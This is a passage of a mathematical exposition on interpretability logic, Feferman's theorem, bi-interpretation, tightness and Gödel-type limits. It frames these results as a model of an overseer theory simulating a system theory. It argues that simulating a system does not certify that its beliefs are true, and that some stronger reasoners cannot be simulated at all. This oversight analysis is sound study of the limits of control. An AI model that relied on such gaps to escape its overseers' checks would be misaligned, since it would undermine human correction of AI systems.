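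The test compares the two theories without requiring T to prove anything about itself, so it avoids the conflict with Gödel's theorem. It also needs only one proof, while Orey's needs infinitely many. A long enough search will find that proof if an interpretation exists, but may run forever if none does.

A related result in Visser's paper on Friedman's ideas shows that the subject matter of such a theory has little effect on what it can simulate. If a sequential theory A has finitely many axioms, we can add to Buss's arithmetic the statement that no contradiction follows from A by a proof whose formulas all stay below a certain complexity. The resulting theory and A interpret each other. A weak arithmetic with one extra Π1 sentence can thus simulate GB, which describes sets and classes of every infinite size, and GB can simulate it.

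### A logic of simulation

These tests tell an outside observer when an interpretation exists. Interpretability logic, which Visser introduced in the 1980s, studies what a theory can itself prove about interpretations. Fix a theory T with a reasonable amount of arithmetic, and let A and B stand for sentences in its language. The notation is:

- □A means "T proves A";
- ◇A means "T does not refute A", or in other words "T + A is consistent";
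- A ▷ B means "T + A interprets T + B".

A believer in A is a reasoner that accepts both T and A. The formula A ▷ B means that a believer in A can simulate a believer in B. A principle belongs to the interpretability logic of T if T proves it no matter which sentences replace its letters.

As Joosten and Visser point out, this means the logic can compare only extensions of a single base theory, so it cannot directly express whether PA interprets ZF. It suits an overseer and an overseen system that share a starting point and differ in what they have added to it. The restriction allows the symbols to be nested, so the logic can express questions such as whether T proves that A ▷ B.

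The basic system is called IL. Its axioms for □ alone are those of provability logic, including the formal version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. Five more axioms govern ▷.

| Axiom | In terms of reasoners | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| J1: □(A → B) → A ▷ B | If T proves that A implies B, a believer in A can simulate a believer in B | The translation that changes nothing will do |
| J2: (A ▷ B) ∧ (B ▷ C) → A ▷ C | Whoever can simulate a believer in B can simulate anyone that believer can simulate | Apply one translation after the other |
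| J3: (A ▷ C) ∧ (B ▷ C) → (A or B) ▷ C | If believers in A and believers in B can both simulate a believer in C, so can a reasoner that accepts only "A or B" | Use the first translation if A is true and the second if it is not |
| J4: A ▷ B → (◇A → ◇B) | If a believer in A can simulate a believer in B, and A is consistent with T, then so is B | This is relative consistency: a refutation of B would translate into a refutation of A |
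| J5: ◇A ▷ A | Whoever holds A to be consistent can simulate a believer in A | This is the arithmetised completeness theorem |

J5 bears most directly on oversight. An overseer convinced that A is false can still follow every step of every argument made by a believer in A, inside a model built for the purpose, as long as the overseer accepts that A is consistent with T. The construction needs more care in a theory without full induction, but Joosten and Visser explain that it still works in almost any arithmetical theory if it is restricted to a suitable initial segment of the theory's numbers.

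IL does not include the principle that if a believer in A can simulate a believer in B and a believer in C, they can also simulate someone who believes both. Orey found a sentence O such that PA interprets both PA + O and PA + ¬O, just as ZF interprets both ZF plus the continuum hypothesis and ZF plus its negation. But PA cannot interpret a theory that contains both O and ¬O unless PA is inconsistent. An overseer that can reconstruct two systems separately therefore can't assume it could reconstruct a system that combined their beliefs.

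### Simulating without being able to prove it

The logic of □ alone is almost the same for every theory. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that Löb's principle and a few simple rules capture everything PA can prove about its own provability in general terms. The result extends to any theory that has a little more than minimal arithmetic and proves no false Σ1 sentences. Saitou and Noguchi have checked Solovay's theorem in Lean. Adding ▷ to the language makes the logic vary from theory to theory. Two extensions of IL cover the cases that logicians understand best.

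| Logic | Principle added to IL | Theories whose logic it is |
|---|---|---|
| ILM | M (Montagna's principle): A ▷ B → (A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C) | PA, ZF and other sequential theories with full induction |
| ILP | P (persistence): A ▷ B → □(A ▷ B) | GB and other sequential theories with finitely many axioms, if strong enough |

Berarducci and Volodya Shavrukov independently proved that ILM contains exactly the interpretability principles that PA can prove. Visser proved the corresponding result for ILP and finitely axiomatized theories, such as GB, that prove that towers of exponentials of any height exist.

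By Montagna's principle, if a believer in A can simulate a believer in B, then a believer in A who also accepts that T proves C can simulate a believer in B who accepts that too. The same is true of any Σ1 claim, such as "this program halts".

In Joosten and Visser's proof, a believer in A matches its own zero with the simulated zero, its own 1 with the simulated 1, and so on. If the believer has full induction, it can prove that this matching covers all its own numbers. The simulated world may contain more numbers, but they all lie above the matched ones. So if a program halts after n steps, it also halts in the simulated world, after the number of steps matched with n.

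This argument fails for GB because GB lacks full induction for properties that involve all classes. Pudlák showed that the matching still works for an initial segment of the numbers, but the step at which the program halts may lie beyond that segment. As a result, Montagna's principle fails for GB, and a simulation in GB can fail to reach the end of a computation that GB proves will halt.

Under the persistence principle, if T + A interprets T + B, then T can prove that it does. The principle holds when T has finitely many axioms, because we can then join them into one sentence. Confirming the interpretation takes only a translation and a single proof, from T + A, of the translation of that sentence together with B. Both are finite, so A ▷ B is a Σ1 claim, and T proves every true Σ1 claim. GB has finitely many axioms, so whenever a believer in A can simulate a believer in B, GB can prove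 it.

For PA, Orey's theorem turns A ▷ B into "for every k, PA + A proves that PA_k + B is consistent". This is a Π2 claim, and PA may fail to prove it even when it is true. Berarducci shows that persistence fails with a small diagram of four "worlds", each of which sees some of the others:

- World 1 sees worlds 2, 3 and 4, and world 2 sees world 3. Worlds 3 and 4 see nothing.
- A separate side link leads from world 3 to world 4.
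- A is true only at world 3, and B only at world 4.

In such a diagram, □C is true at a world if C is true at every world it sees. A ▷ B is true at a world w if every world that w sees where A is true has a side link to a world that w also sees where B is true. World 1 sees both ends of the side link from world 3 to world 4, so A ▷ B is true at world 1. World 2 sees world 3 but not world 4, so A ▷ B is false at world 2. Since world 1 sees world 2, □(A ▷ B) is false at world 1, even though A ▷ B is true there.

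Berarducci's main theorems convert diagrams like this into sentences of arithmetic. For some A and B, PA + A interprets PA + B, but PA cannot prove that it does. The diagram also shows that PA may be unable to prove the relative consistency statement one would expect to follow from an interpretation, "if A is consistent with PA, then so is B". That statement is false at world 2, which has access to a world where A is true but to none where B is. J4 does not help, because PA would first have to prove its premise, A ▷ B.

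An overseer in this position can still handle each proof as it arrives. PA + A proves the translation of every axiom of PA + B, so a search for the proof the overseer needs will always succeed eventually. But the overseer has no guarantee in advance that this will keep working.

Joosten and colleagues use a variant of Feferman's device to recover part of the guarantee. They replace the overseen theory with a copy that contains an axiom only when packaged with the overseer's proof of its translation. Even a weak theory of arithmetic proves that the overseer interprets this copy, more or less by definition. If the translation really is an interpretation, the copy has the same theorems as the original, but the overseer may be unable to prove that no axiom is missing. Similarly, an overseer that accepted only axioms with a verified translation could prove that the simulation works for everything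 it has admitted, but perhaps not that it will be able to admit everything the system uses.

### What all reasonable theories have in common

An overseer that doesn't know which kind of theory it is dealing with would want principles that hold for every theory with a minimum of arithmetic. These principles must belong to both ILM and ILP, which rules out both M and P. Nobody had a full list of them in March 2026, when *Ultrafilter Extensions for Veltman Semantics* (Frigola González, Joosten and colleagues, 2026) called the question a "long-standing open problem".

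Several proposed answers have failed. An early candidate, which de Jongh and Veltman reported in *Provability Logics for Relative Interpretability*, was IL with one additional axiom called W: A ▷ B → A ▷ (B ∧ □¬A). According to W, if a believer in A can simulate a believer in B, it can also simulate one who thinks that T refutes A. W does hold in all reasonable theories, but it is not enough. Joosten and Visser describe a further principle, M₀, which weakens Montagna's by replacing the belief that A is true with the belief that A is consistent:

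**M₀: A ▷ B → (◇A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).**

M₀ still holds in theories without full induction. A reasoner that believes A is consistent can choose to build a world in which the relevant computation finishes early enough to fall within the part of the numbers that the simulation preserves.

Joosten and Visser put forward a new conjecture in 2000. In *The many faces of interpretability*, Joosten and Goris refuted a conjecture about the common logic by studying diagrams like the one above. *A new principle in the interpretability logic of all reasonable arithmetical theories* (2011) added a principle that does not follow from those known before it. Goris and Joosten then found two infinite families of further principles in *Two New Series of Principles in the Interpretability Logic* (2019). Frigola González and colleagues identified a condition that every diagram for ILM and every diagram for ILP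 satisfies, but proved that no formula of the logic expresses it. So a feature the diagrams share need not correspond to any principle that could be added to the list.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has fixed which theories count as reasonable. Joosten and Visser deliberately leave the term open, and would accept whichever class of theories turns out to have an elegant common logic. *An overview of Generalised Veltman Semantics* (2020) reports that the interpretability logic of individual theories is also unknown for essentially every theory outside the two classes in the table. Primitive recursive arithmetic, a standard system weaker than PA, has neither finitely many axioms nor full induction. Joosten and colleagues still listed its interpretability logic as open in 2024.

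## What a translation preserves: consistency, but not truth

Suppose a system tells an overseer that a certain program will halt. The program goes through all possible proofs from the axioms of PA and stops if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. PA is consistent, so the program runs forever and the claim is false. But an overseer that reasons in PA can still translate every step of the system's reasoning, and can show that the system will never contradict itself unless PA does. This follows from a theorem that Feferman published in 1960:

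**PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA).**

PA + ¬Con(PA) is unsound because the added Σ1 sentence is false, but it is consistent for the same reason as ZFC plus the claim that ZFC is inconsistent.

### Deriving the theorem from Löb's axiom

The axioms of interpretability logic are enough to derive Feferman's theorem. Löb's axiom, applied to the sentence ¬A, is □(□¬A → ¬A) → □¬A. Turned round, it becomes

**◇A → ◇(A ∧ □¬A).**

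In words, if A is consistent with T, then so is "A is true, and T refutes A". Write B for A ∧ □¬A. Then:

1. B ▷ B, by J1, because the translation that changes nothing will do.
2. ◇A ▷ ◇B, by J1 and the formula above, and ◇B ▷ B, by J5, the completeness construction. Applying one translation after the other (J2) gives ◇A ▷ B.
3. (B or ◇A) ▷ B, by J3, which combines the translations from steps 1 and 2.
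4. A ▷ B, because A implies "B or ◇A". If T refutes A, then B holds, and if T does not refute A, then ◇A holds.

So a reasoner that accepts A can simulate one that also believes T refutes A. If A is "0 = 0" and T is PA, step 4 is Feferman's theorem, because PA refutes "0 = 0" exactly when PA is inconsistent. ZF and GB obey the same axioms, so each also interprets itself together with the claim that it is inconsistent.

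The translation depends on whether PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, the translated numbers are the overseer's own numbers. If PA is consistent, they are the objects of the model that the completeness construction builds for PA + ¬Con(PA). PA proves that the translated axioms hold in either case, so the overseer never has to determine whether PA is consistent.

*Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* reaches the same result through the Π1 test, showing that PA proves every Π1 theorem of PA + ¬Con(PA). Suppose that PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a Π1 sentence π. Then PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, π is true. Working inside PA, suppose also that PA proves π. If π were false, a finite calculation would confirm a counterexample, so PA would also prove ¬π. PA would then be inconsistent, which would make π true after all. So PA proves "if PA proves π, then π", and by Löb's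 theorem PA proves π. The system's false axiom therefore gives it no Π1 theorem that the overseer lacks, and the Π1 test cannot detect it.

By contrast, PA cannot interpret PA + Con(PA), because the true belief Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence that PA does not prove. More generally, a consistent theory with listable axioms doesn't interpret its own consistency, which *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) describes as a natural strengthening of Gödel's second theorem. An overseer in PA can thus simulate a system that wrongly believes PA is inconsistent, but not one that rightly believes it is consistent, so the existence of a translation is no evidence that the system's beliefs are true.

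### Numbers that the overseer does not have

The system's claim changes meaning when the overseer translates the word "number". As in the proof of Montagna's principle, an overseer in PA can match its own numbers with translated ones, starting from 0. Berarducci proves that this matching preserves sums and products and leaves no gaps, so the overseer's numbers form an initial stretch of the translated ones, and there may be more translated numbers above them.

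If PA is consistent, none of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on encodes a proof of 0 = 1. A check that a computer always finishes gives the same result for a number and its match, so none of the matched numbers encodes such a proof either. The translated number that does encode one must therefore be larger than every matched number. Inside the translated world, it is an ordinary finite number and its proof is a finite list of lines. But the list has more lines than any number the overseer could count to, and the program in the opening example will never reach the number that encodes it.

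Berarducci turns this picture into an exact criterion. PA + A interprets PA + B if and only if we can extend every model of PA + A to a model of PA + B by adding numbers only at the top. This explains why PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA) but not PA + Con(PA). Adding numbers can introduce a "proof" of 0 = 1 but can't remove one, and some models of PA already contain one, since otherwise PA would prove Con(PA).

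The same picture shows which of the system's conclusions the overseer can take over.

| What the system proves | What holds in the translated world | What holds of the overseer's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Π1: every number passes the check | Every translated number passes, including the matches of the overseer's numbers | The claim is true, and the overseer can prove it |
| Σ1: some number passes the check | Some translated number passes, perhaps only one above the matched numbers | The claim may be false |
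| Π2: for every number there is another such that the pair passes | Every translated number has a partner, perhaps only one above the matched numbers | The claim may be false |

PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a false Π2 claim about a program that ignores its input and searches for a contradiction in PA. The theory proves that this program halts on every input, but the program actually halts on none.

The entry for Π1 claims applies to overseers with full induction, such as PA and ZF. In GB, the matching may be incomplete, so a Π1 claim that holds in the translated world might still fail for an unmatched number.

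Some philosophers have argued that an interpretation preserves meaning as well as provability. Engler (2018), in *Does relative interpretation preserve meaning?*, attributes to Crispin Wright the argument that meaning is use, use in mathematics is proof, and interpretations preserve proof. Engler's counterexample is Feferman's theorem that PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA). If the translation of ¬Con(PA) still expressed the inconsistency of PA, then PA would prove that the original and the translation are equivalent. Since PA proves the translation, it would also prove its own inconsistency, which is impossible because PA proves no false Σ1 sentences. This reasoning applies to every interpretation of PA + ¬Con(PA) in PA.

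### Faithful interpretation

Logicians have defined several stricter relations between theories, and one might hope that one of them would rule out cases like Feferman's. An ordinary interpretation ensures that the overseer proves the translation of every theorem of the system, but the overseer may also prove translations of sentences that the system can't prove. For example, ZF proves the usual translation of Con(PA), while PA does not prove Con(PA). An overseer in ZF that used this translation to predict the conclusions of a system in PA would expect too much. A faithful interpretation prevents this mistake. Engler and Zayton (2026), in *Rigid Theories*, define it as follows:

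**A translation τ is a faithful interpretation of S in T if, for every sentence A in the language of S, S proves A exactly when T proves τ(A).**

For theories that extend PA, faithfulness implies that the system must prove every Σ1 theorem of the overseer, as Engler lists. If the overseer proves that a program halts, the matching carries the halting computation into the translated world, so the overseer also proves the translated claim. By faithfulness, the system then proves the original claim.

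However, the condition guarantees that the system accepts the overseer's Σ1 claims, whereas the overseer in Feferman's case needed protection from the system's Σ1 claims. If the overseer is PA, the condition hardly restricts the system, because PA's Σ1 theorems are all true and any system that includes Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. A theorem of Feferman, Georg Kreisel and Orey implies that PA can faithfully interpret any theory with listable axioms that it can interpret at all, and Engler and Zayton recall the same fact about Q. So PA can faithfully interpret PA + ¬Con(PA). The overseer can use this interpretation to predict exactly what the system will conclude, including the false conclusion that the program halts.

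### Mutual interpretation

Two theories are mutually interpretable if each interprets the other. Then if one is consistent, so is the other, and if both extend PA in the language of PA, they prove the same Π1 sentences.

Gruza, Kołodziejczyk and Łełyk (2026), in *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic*, give the example of ZF and ZFC + GCH. GCH, the generalized continuum hypothesis, is the claim that, for every infinite set, no size lies strictly between the size of the set and the size of the collection of all its subsets. ZFC + GCH includes the axioms of ZF, so it interprets ZF by the translation that changes nothing. In the other direction, ZF proves that the constructible sets satisfy ZFC + GCH.

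Two theories can be mutually interpretable and still contradict each other. ZF with the continuum hypothesis and ZF with its negation are mutually interpretable, because each includes ZF and ZF interprets both. PA and PA + ¬Con(PA) are mutually interpretable for the same reason.

The definition doesn't require the two translations to undo each other. Suppose a reasoner in ZF lives in a universe where some sets are not constructible. It passes to the constructible sets, which form a model of ZFC + GCH, and then uses the trivial translation to return to ZF. This round trip leaves it with only the constructible sets.

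### Retraction

A retraction requires one of the theories to recover what it started with:

**S is a retract of T if each interprets the other and S proves that a round trip through T gives back a copy of the original objects.**

A reasoner in S builds a model of T out of its own objects, then builds a model of S out of that model's objects. Some formula in the language of S must pair the objects of the second model with the original ones in a way that preserves every relation. Logicians call such a pairing a definable isomorphism.

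The usual example involves numbers and finite sets. Let ZF_fin be ZF with the axiom that an infinite set exists replaced by its negation. Wilhelm Ackermann read numbers as finite sets by letting x belong to y if the binary digit of y in position x is 1, counting positions from zero at the right. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it represents the set whose members are 0 and 2. The number 0 has no digit equal to 1, so it represents the empty set. Von Neumann's scheme picks out some of these sets to serve as numbers, and PA proves that they form a copy of the original numbers. PA is therefore a retract of ZF_fin.

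The trip that starts from the sets is less reliable because it returns only the sets that some number encodes, and the axioms of ZF_fin do not ensure that every set has such a number. Enayat (2024) reports a result, obtained with Visser and James Schmerl, that ZF_fin is not a retract of PA, even if the round trip only has to preserve the truth of each sentence.

A system can be a retract of its overseer and still hold false beliefs. Suppose the overseer reasons in PA and the system in PA + ¬Con(PA), and the round trip starts from the system. The system accepts all the axioms of PA, so it can read the overseer's theory without changing anything. To get back, it uses Feferman's translation, which keeps the original numbers if PA is inconsistent. The system falsely believes that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that it gets back exactly what it started with.

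### Bi-interpretation

Two theories are bi-interpretable if a single pair of interpretations makes each a retract of the other. Each reasoner can then confirm that translating into the other's language and back loses nothing.

ZF_fin becomes bi-interpretable with PA if we add the axiom that, for every set, some set contains its members, their members, and so on. Kaye and Wong (2007) found that the usual statement of the equivalence between arithmetic and finite set theory, which logicians had long treated as well known, was imprecise. The equivalence depends on how one formulates ZF before negating the axiom of infinity, and on what it means for two interpretations to be inverse to each other.

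Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-interpretability Implies Synonymy*, note that bi-interpretation preserves many properties of a theory, such as whether finitely many axioms are enough. They compare it with synonymy, a stricter relation in which the round trip must return the original objects and relations, not just a copy. For theories that can code finite sequences of their objects, they prove that a bi-interpretation implies synonymy if both translations represent each object by a single object and leave "equals" unchanged. PA and the strengthened finite set theory are synonymous.

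Even synonymous theories can contradict each other. Glazer and Meadows (2026) give a simple example in *Loose Inductive Set Theories*, using one relation symbol, R. In one theory, everything bears R to itself, and in the other, nothing does. The second theory's R translates into the first as "R holds and the two objects are different", and the first theory's R translates into the second as "R holds or the two objects are the same". Each round trip restores the original relation exactly.

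This contradiction is harmless because the two reasoners are using one symbol for different relations, as if one person wrote "≤" where another wrote "<". Once they notice this, they no longer disagree. In Feferman's case, by contrast, the system is wrong about whether a program halts.

### Other readings of the same axioms

A theory can also interpret itself, by giving its own vocabulary a second reading under which all its axioms still hold. Engler and Zayton call a theory rigid if every such reading is a copy of the original, with a definable isomorphism between the two. They relate rigidity to the view, going back to David Hilbert, that axioms determine the meaning of their terms. They prove that the standard theory of addition and multiplication for real numbers is rigid. So is Presburger arithmetic, which describes addition of whole numbers but not multiplication.

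Feferman's theorem already shows that PA is not rigid, and Engler and Zayton construct infinitely many different readings of it. They start with an Orey sentence O₁, meaning that PA can interpret both PA + O₁ and PA + ¬O₁. They then take an Orey sentence O₂ for PA + O₁, an Orey sentence O₃ for PA + O₁ + O₂, and so on. For each n, PA interprets the theory that adds ¬Oₙ and all the earlier Orey sentences to PA. Any two of these theories contradict each other, so no two of the readings agree on every sentence. The same construction works for ZF.

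In arithmetic, further axioms can remove the ambiguity. The theory of all true sentences of arithmetic is rigid, although no computer could list its axioms. But Engler and Zayton prove that no consistent extension of ZFC (set theory with the axiom of choice) in its own language is rigid, so further axioms can't remove the ambiguity there.

Engler and Zayton's proof uses a construction called an ultrapower. In the simplest version, infinite sequences of objects take the place of single objects. An ultrafilter is a consistent way of declaring some sets of positions "large". Either a set or its complement is large, but not both, and in this construction no finite set is large. Two sequences count as equal if they agree at a large set of positions, and other relations work the same way. The constant sequence 7, 7, 7, … represents the number 7. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … also counts as a finite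 number, because every entry is a finite number. But it agrees with the constant sequence for 7 at only one position, so it isn't 7, and for the same reason it isn't any other number from the original universe. It may be impossible to define a particular ultrafilter in ZFC, so Engler and Zayton use a more elaborate construction by Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah that combines all of them.

Every sentence of set theory has the same truth value in the new universe as in the old one, yet ZFC proves that the new universe contains "finite" numbers that the old one lacks. An overseer that used this translation would get the right answer to every question it could state, even though the translated words would no longer refer to its own numbers. So a translation can change what words refer to without being misleading. Feferman's translation misleads because the extra numbers change the truth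 value of a sentence that the system asserts.

### Why bi-interpretable extensions of PA agree

Although PA has many readings of itself, Engler and Zayton observe that only copies of the original can take part in a retraction. This follows from work by Visser, who proved that PA has a property now called tightness. Enayat (2017), in *Variations on a Visserian Theme*, defines it as follows:

**A theory is tight if any two bi-interpretable extensions of it, in its own language, have the same theorems.**

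The main idea of the proof for PA is that translating back can't remove numbers that the first translation added. Suppose U and V extend PA in its own language and are bi-interpretable. Let M be the numbers of a reasoner in U. The reasoner builds a model N of V out of M, then a model M′ of U out of N.

- By the matching described earlier, M forms an initial stretch of N, and N forms an initial stretch of M′.
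- Because U and V are bi-interpretable, a definable isomorphism pairs the whole of M with the whole of M′.
- Both the isomorphism and the matching send 0 to 0 and successors to successors. By induction, they agree on every number in M.
- The isomorphism reaches every number in M′, so the matching does too. If N had numbers above those of M, their counterparts in M′ would lie beyond the reach of the matching. So N has no extra numbers.

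N is therefore a copy of M, so every theorem of V is true in M. Since this holds for every model of U, U proves every theorem of V. By the same argument with the theories exchanged, V proves every theorem of U.

Each half of the proof uses only one of the two round trips, so U proves everything that V proves even if U is merely a retract of V. PA + ¬Con(PA) can be a retract of PA, but PA cannot be a retract of PA + ¬Con(PA), because PA would then have to prove its own inconsistency.

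Enayat introduced a still stronger property, solidity, which concerns models. Suppose a model of a theory defines a second model of the same theory, the second defines a third, and the first can define an isomorphism between itself and the third. If the theory is solid, the first can also define an isomorphism between itself and the second. Every solid theory is tight. Enayat proved that PA, ZF and second-order arithmetic, which describes numbers and sets of numbers, are all solid. Since ZF is therefore tight, ZF and ZFC + GCH, which have different theorems, are not bi-interpretable, even though each interprets the other.

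Two extensions of a weaker set theory can disagree and still be bi-interpretable. In *Bi-interpretation in Weak Set Theories*, Freire and Hamkins (2020) found distinct bi-interpretable extensions of Zermelo's original set theory, and of ZFC without power set, the axiom that the subsets of any set form a set. Glazer and Meadows have now shown that Kripke-Platek set theory, which restricts how one may form new sets, is neither solid nor tight.

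Their proof that the theory isn't solid starts from its smallest standard universe that includes the set of whole numbers, where every set is constructible. Using a version of forcing, one can define within this universe a collection c of whole numbers that is not one of its sets, and then describe a larger universe in which c is a set. One returns by keeping only the constructible sets of the larger universe, which form a copy of the smaller one. So the round trip succeeds even though the larger universe, unlike the smaller one, has sets that aren't constructible. This can't happen in ZF, where every definable collection of whole numbers is already a set.

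Gruza and colleagues showed that PA is not the weakest solid theory of its kind, although these failures had suggested that theories such as PA and ZF might be. The theory IΣₙ restricts PA's induction to properties up to a complexity that increases with n. For every n, they found a solid theory stronger than IΣₙ but weaker than PA. Roughly, its axioms require that either PA holds or the numbers form one particular model in which induction fails just above the complexity that IΣₙ covers. Some of these theories are too weak even to interpret PA. Full induction is therefore sufficient but not necessary for this kind of agreement in arithmetic.

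Tightness makes bi-interpretation much less useful for scalable oversight than it first appears. Suppose the overseer and the system both extend PA in the language of arithmetic, and the system can prove something that the overseer can't. If they were bi-interpretable, the overseer could already prove everything the system proves, so they are not. This holds whether the additional theorem is true or false. Bi-interpretation could still help an overseer in PA supervise a system that reasons about finite sets, because the two use different vocabularies and the system might find proofs much faster. But to supervise a system that can prove more arithmetic, an overseer in PA needs a weaker relation, together with some other reason to believe the claims that the relation does not guarantee.

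## Which reasoners cannot be simulated by which

Interpretation asks less of an overseer than retraction or bi-interpretation, but some reasoners are beyond even that. PA cannot interpret PA + Con(PA), and one might guess that a system must know at least as much arithmetic as its overseer to escape it in this way. In fact it needs very little. If a system accepts only Robinson's arithmetic Q and the single sentence Con(PA), an overseer in PA still can't simulate it. This follows from Visser's version of Gödel's second theorem, with Q as the weak arithmetic:

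**If U has listable axioms and interprets Q + Con(U), then U is inconsistent.**

### Gödel's theorem for interpretations

The proof is easier with Buss's weak arithmetic, B, in place of Q, because B can formalize Gödel's reasoning. Let A be B + Con(U), and suppose that U interprets A.

1. B has finitely many axioms, so A does too. "U interprets A" is therefore a true Σ1 claim, and B proves it.
2. By the relative consistency argument, B then proves that if U is consistent, so is A.
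3. A contains both B and Con(U), so A proves Con(A).
4. By Gödel's theorem, A is inconsistent. U interprets A, so the contradiction in A translates into a contradiction in U.

Pudlák showed how to replace B with Q by discarding numbers that lack the needed properties. For example, Q proves that 0 + x = x when x = 0, and that if the equation holds for x then it holds for the successor of x. But Q has no induction, so it cannot conclude that the equation holds for every x. Instead, one can take the numbers that satisfy the equation as a new and possibly smaller domain. Further steps of this kind, using a technique due to Solovay, lead to an initial segment of Q's numbers on which every axiom of B holds. If no number encodes a contradiction in U, then no number in the segment does, so Con(U) still holds there. Q + Con(U) therefore interprets B + Con(U), and any theory that interprets Q + Con(U)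 also interprets B + Con(U).

Visser adds that the theorem also holds for forcing, so an overseer can't avoid it by switching to that more flexible kind of translation. But the theorem needs some arithmetic. The still weaker theory R, which contains little more than facts about particular numbers, can interpret R + Con(R) if one writes the consistency sentence suitably.

So no consistent overseer can simulate a reasoner that has basic arithmetic and asserts the overseer's consistency, even though the overseer presumably hopes that assertion is true. The reasoner can always simulate the overseer, because the completeness construction lets Q + Con(U) interpret U, as Visser explains in the paper on Friedman's ideas. Every consistent overseer with listable axioms therefore has some reasoner strictly above it. The overseer could adopt Con(U) as a new axiom, but then it reasons in U + Con(U) and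 can't simulate a system that asserts the consistency of that theory.

### Treating concepts as objects

Gödel's theorem involves numbering a theory's proofs, so it applies only where one of the reasoners does some arithmetic. Pakhomov and Visser proved a similar limit whose statement doesn't mention arithmetic. Take any theory T and add a second kind of object, called a class. Then add an axiom for each property φ that one can express without the words "every class" or "some class":

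∃X ∀y (y ∈ X ↔ φ(y)).

The axiom states that some class X contains exactly the original objects that have the property φ. This principle is called predicative comprehension. A definition that referred to all classes would be impredicative, because the class being defined would be among them. Write PC(T) for T with classes and predicative comprehension. Their theorem is:

**If T is consistent and has finitely many axioms, then no translation that represents each object by a single object interprets PC(T) in T.**

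A small example shows why the theorem is plausible and why it needs the condition about single objects. Suppose T's only axiom is that there are exactly three objects. PC(T) then has those three objects and eight classes of them, counting the empty class. Three objects are too few to represent all eleven, but the 27 ordered triples of objects are enough. The condition makes no difference to an overseer that can code finite lists, because it can code each triple as a single object.

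Counting is not enough when T has infinitely many objects, so Pakhomov and Visser reduce the problem to Gödel's theorem. Suppose T interpreted PC(T). Repeating the translation would give T classes of classes, and with them ordered pairs and relations. A forcing construction then uses the relations to code finite lists. If a theory has finitely many axioms and can code lists, adding classes to it is enough to interpret Buss's arithmetic together with the theory's consistency sentence. T would then interpret its own consistency by forcing, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless T is inconsistent.

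Logicians already knew two cases of the same kind for theories with infinitely many axioms. ZF doesn't interpret GB, which adds classes to ZF, and PA doesn't interpret ACA₀, which adds classes of numbers to PA. In each case, the theory with classes is mutually interpretable with Buss's arithmetic plus the statement that the original theory is consistent. An overseer can therefore fail to simulate a system that agrees with it about every object the overseer recognises and differs only in treating the overseer's concepts as further objects.

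### Stronger, equal and incomparable reasoners

Interpretation gives a way to rank reasoners by strength. *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng 2020) calls a theory S weaker than a theory T if T interprets S but S doesn't interpret T, and calls mutually interpretable theories equally strong. So ZF is weaker than GB, while PA and PA + ¬Con(PA) are equally strong even though PA + ¬Con(PA) is unsound.

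Two theories are incomparable if neither interprets the other. Pakhomov and Lazar (2026), in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength*, trace the discovery that such pairs exist back at least to Richard Montague. One pair comes from a sentence that Barkley Rosser devised. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is an arithmetical sentence ρ that PA proves equivalent to the following:

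**For every proof of ρ in PA, there is a proof of ¬ρ with a smaller code number.**

If PA is consistent, it proves neither ρ nor ¬ρ, so PA + ρ and PA + ¬ρ are both consistent. By the Π1 test, one of them interprets the other only if it proves all the other's Π1 theorems.

- **PA + ¬ρ does not interpret PA + ρ.** Searching below a given number is a finite check, so ρ is itself a Π1 sentence. PA + ¬ρ can't prove ρ without contradicting itself.
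- **PA + ρ does not interpret PA + ¬ρ.** Let ρ′ be the reverse claim, that for every proof of ¬ρ there is a proof of ρ with a smaller code number. This is also Π1. It follows from ¬ρ, which implies that some proof of ρ comes before every proof of ¬ρ. But ρ and ρ′ together imply that neither ρ nor ¬ρ has a proof, because whichever proof came first would violate one of them. So if PA + ρ proved ρ′, it would prove that PA does not refute ρ, and hence that PA + ρ is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out.

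An overseer that reasons in PA + ρ can't simulate a system that reasons in PA + ¬ρ, or vice versa, so neither is the more capable reasoner in this sense. But a third reasoner could simulate both by applying one set of axioms to one kind of object and the other set to a second kind.

The pair is also a problem for the philosopher Penelope Maddy's maxim for choosing new axioms, "maximize interpretability strength", which Walsh (2021) discusses in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. Adding either ρ or ¬ρ to PA increases its interpretability strength, but adding both would make it inconsistent.

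### Whether the theories people use line up

Nobody would adopt ρ as an axiom for its own sake, and many set theorists believe that any two theories people do adopt are comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes large cardinal axioms as the standard way to move up the order of interpretability. These axioms assert that very large infinite sizes exist, such as the inaccessible cardinals behind Lean. The philosopher Peter Koellner holds that interpretability well-orders the theories that "arise in nature", meaning that any two of them are comparable and no sequence of them gets weaker forever.

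Hamkins (2022) quotes several claims, including Koellner's, in *Nonlinearity and Illfoundedness in the Hierarchy of Large Cardinal Consistency Strength*, and then argues against them. Most of the others concern a related order, consistency strength, in which S is no stronger than T if a fixed base theory proves that the consistency of T implies that of S. The two orders often agree, but not always. For example, PA + ρ and PA + ¬ρ have the same consistency strength, as do GB and ZF.

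The evidence for a well-ordering is striking. Measurable cardinals come from measure theory, Ramsey cardinals from problems about colouring graphs, and compact cardinals from the study of infinitely long formulas. These ideas are comparable in strength, though there was no obvious reason for them to be. Walsh's examples range from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, and even those that contradict each other are comparable.

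The best argument that this isn't a coincidence comes from how set theorists compare theories. Meadows (2025) describes the usual procedure in *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis*. To place a theory T, set theorists look for a large cardinal axiom that matches it. They use forcing to get from the large cardinal axiom to T, and they get back by restricting the universe, much as Gödel did with the constructible sets. Neither step changes the whole numbers, so T and the matching axiom agree about arithmetic. Two large cardinal axioms are usually easy to compare, because the stronger one typically provides a smaller universe in which the weaker one holds.

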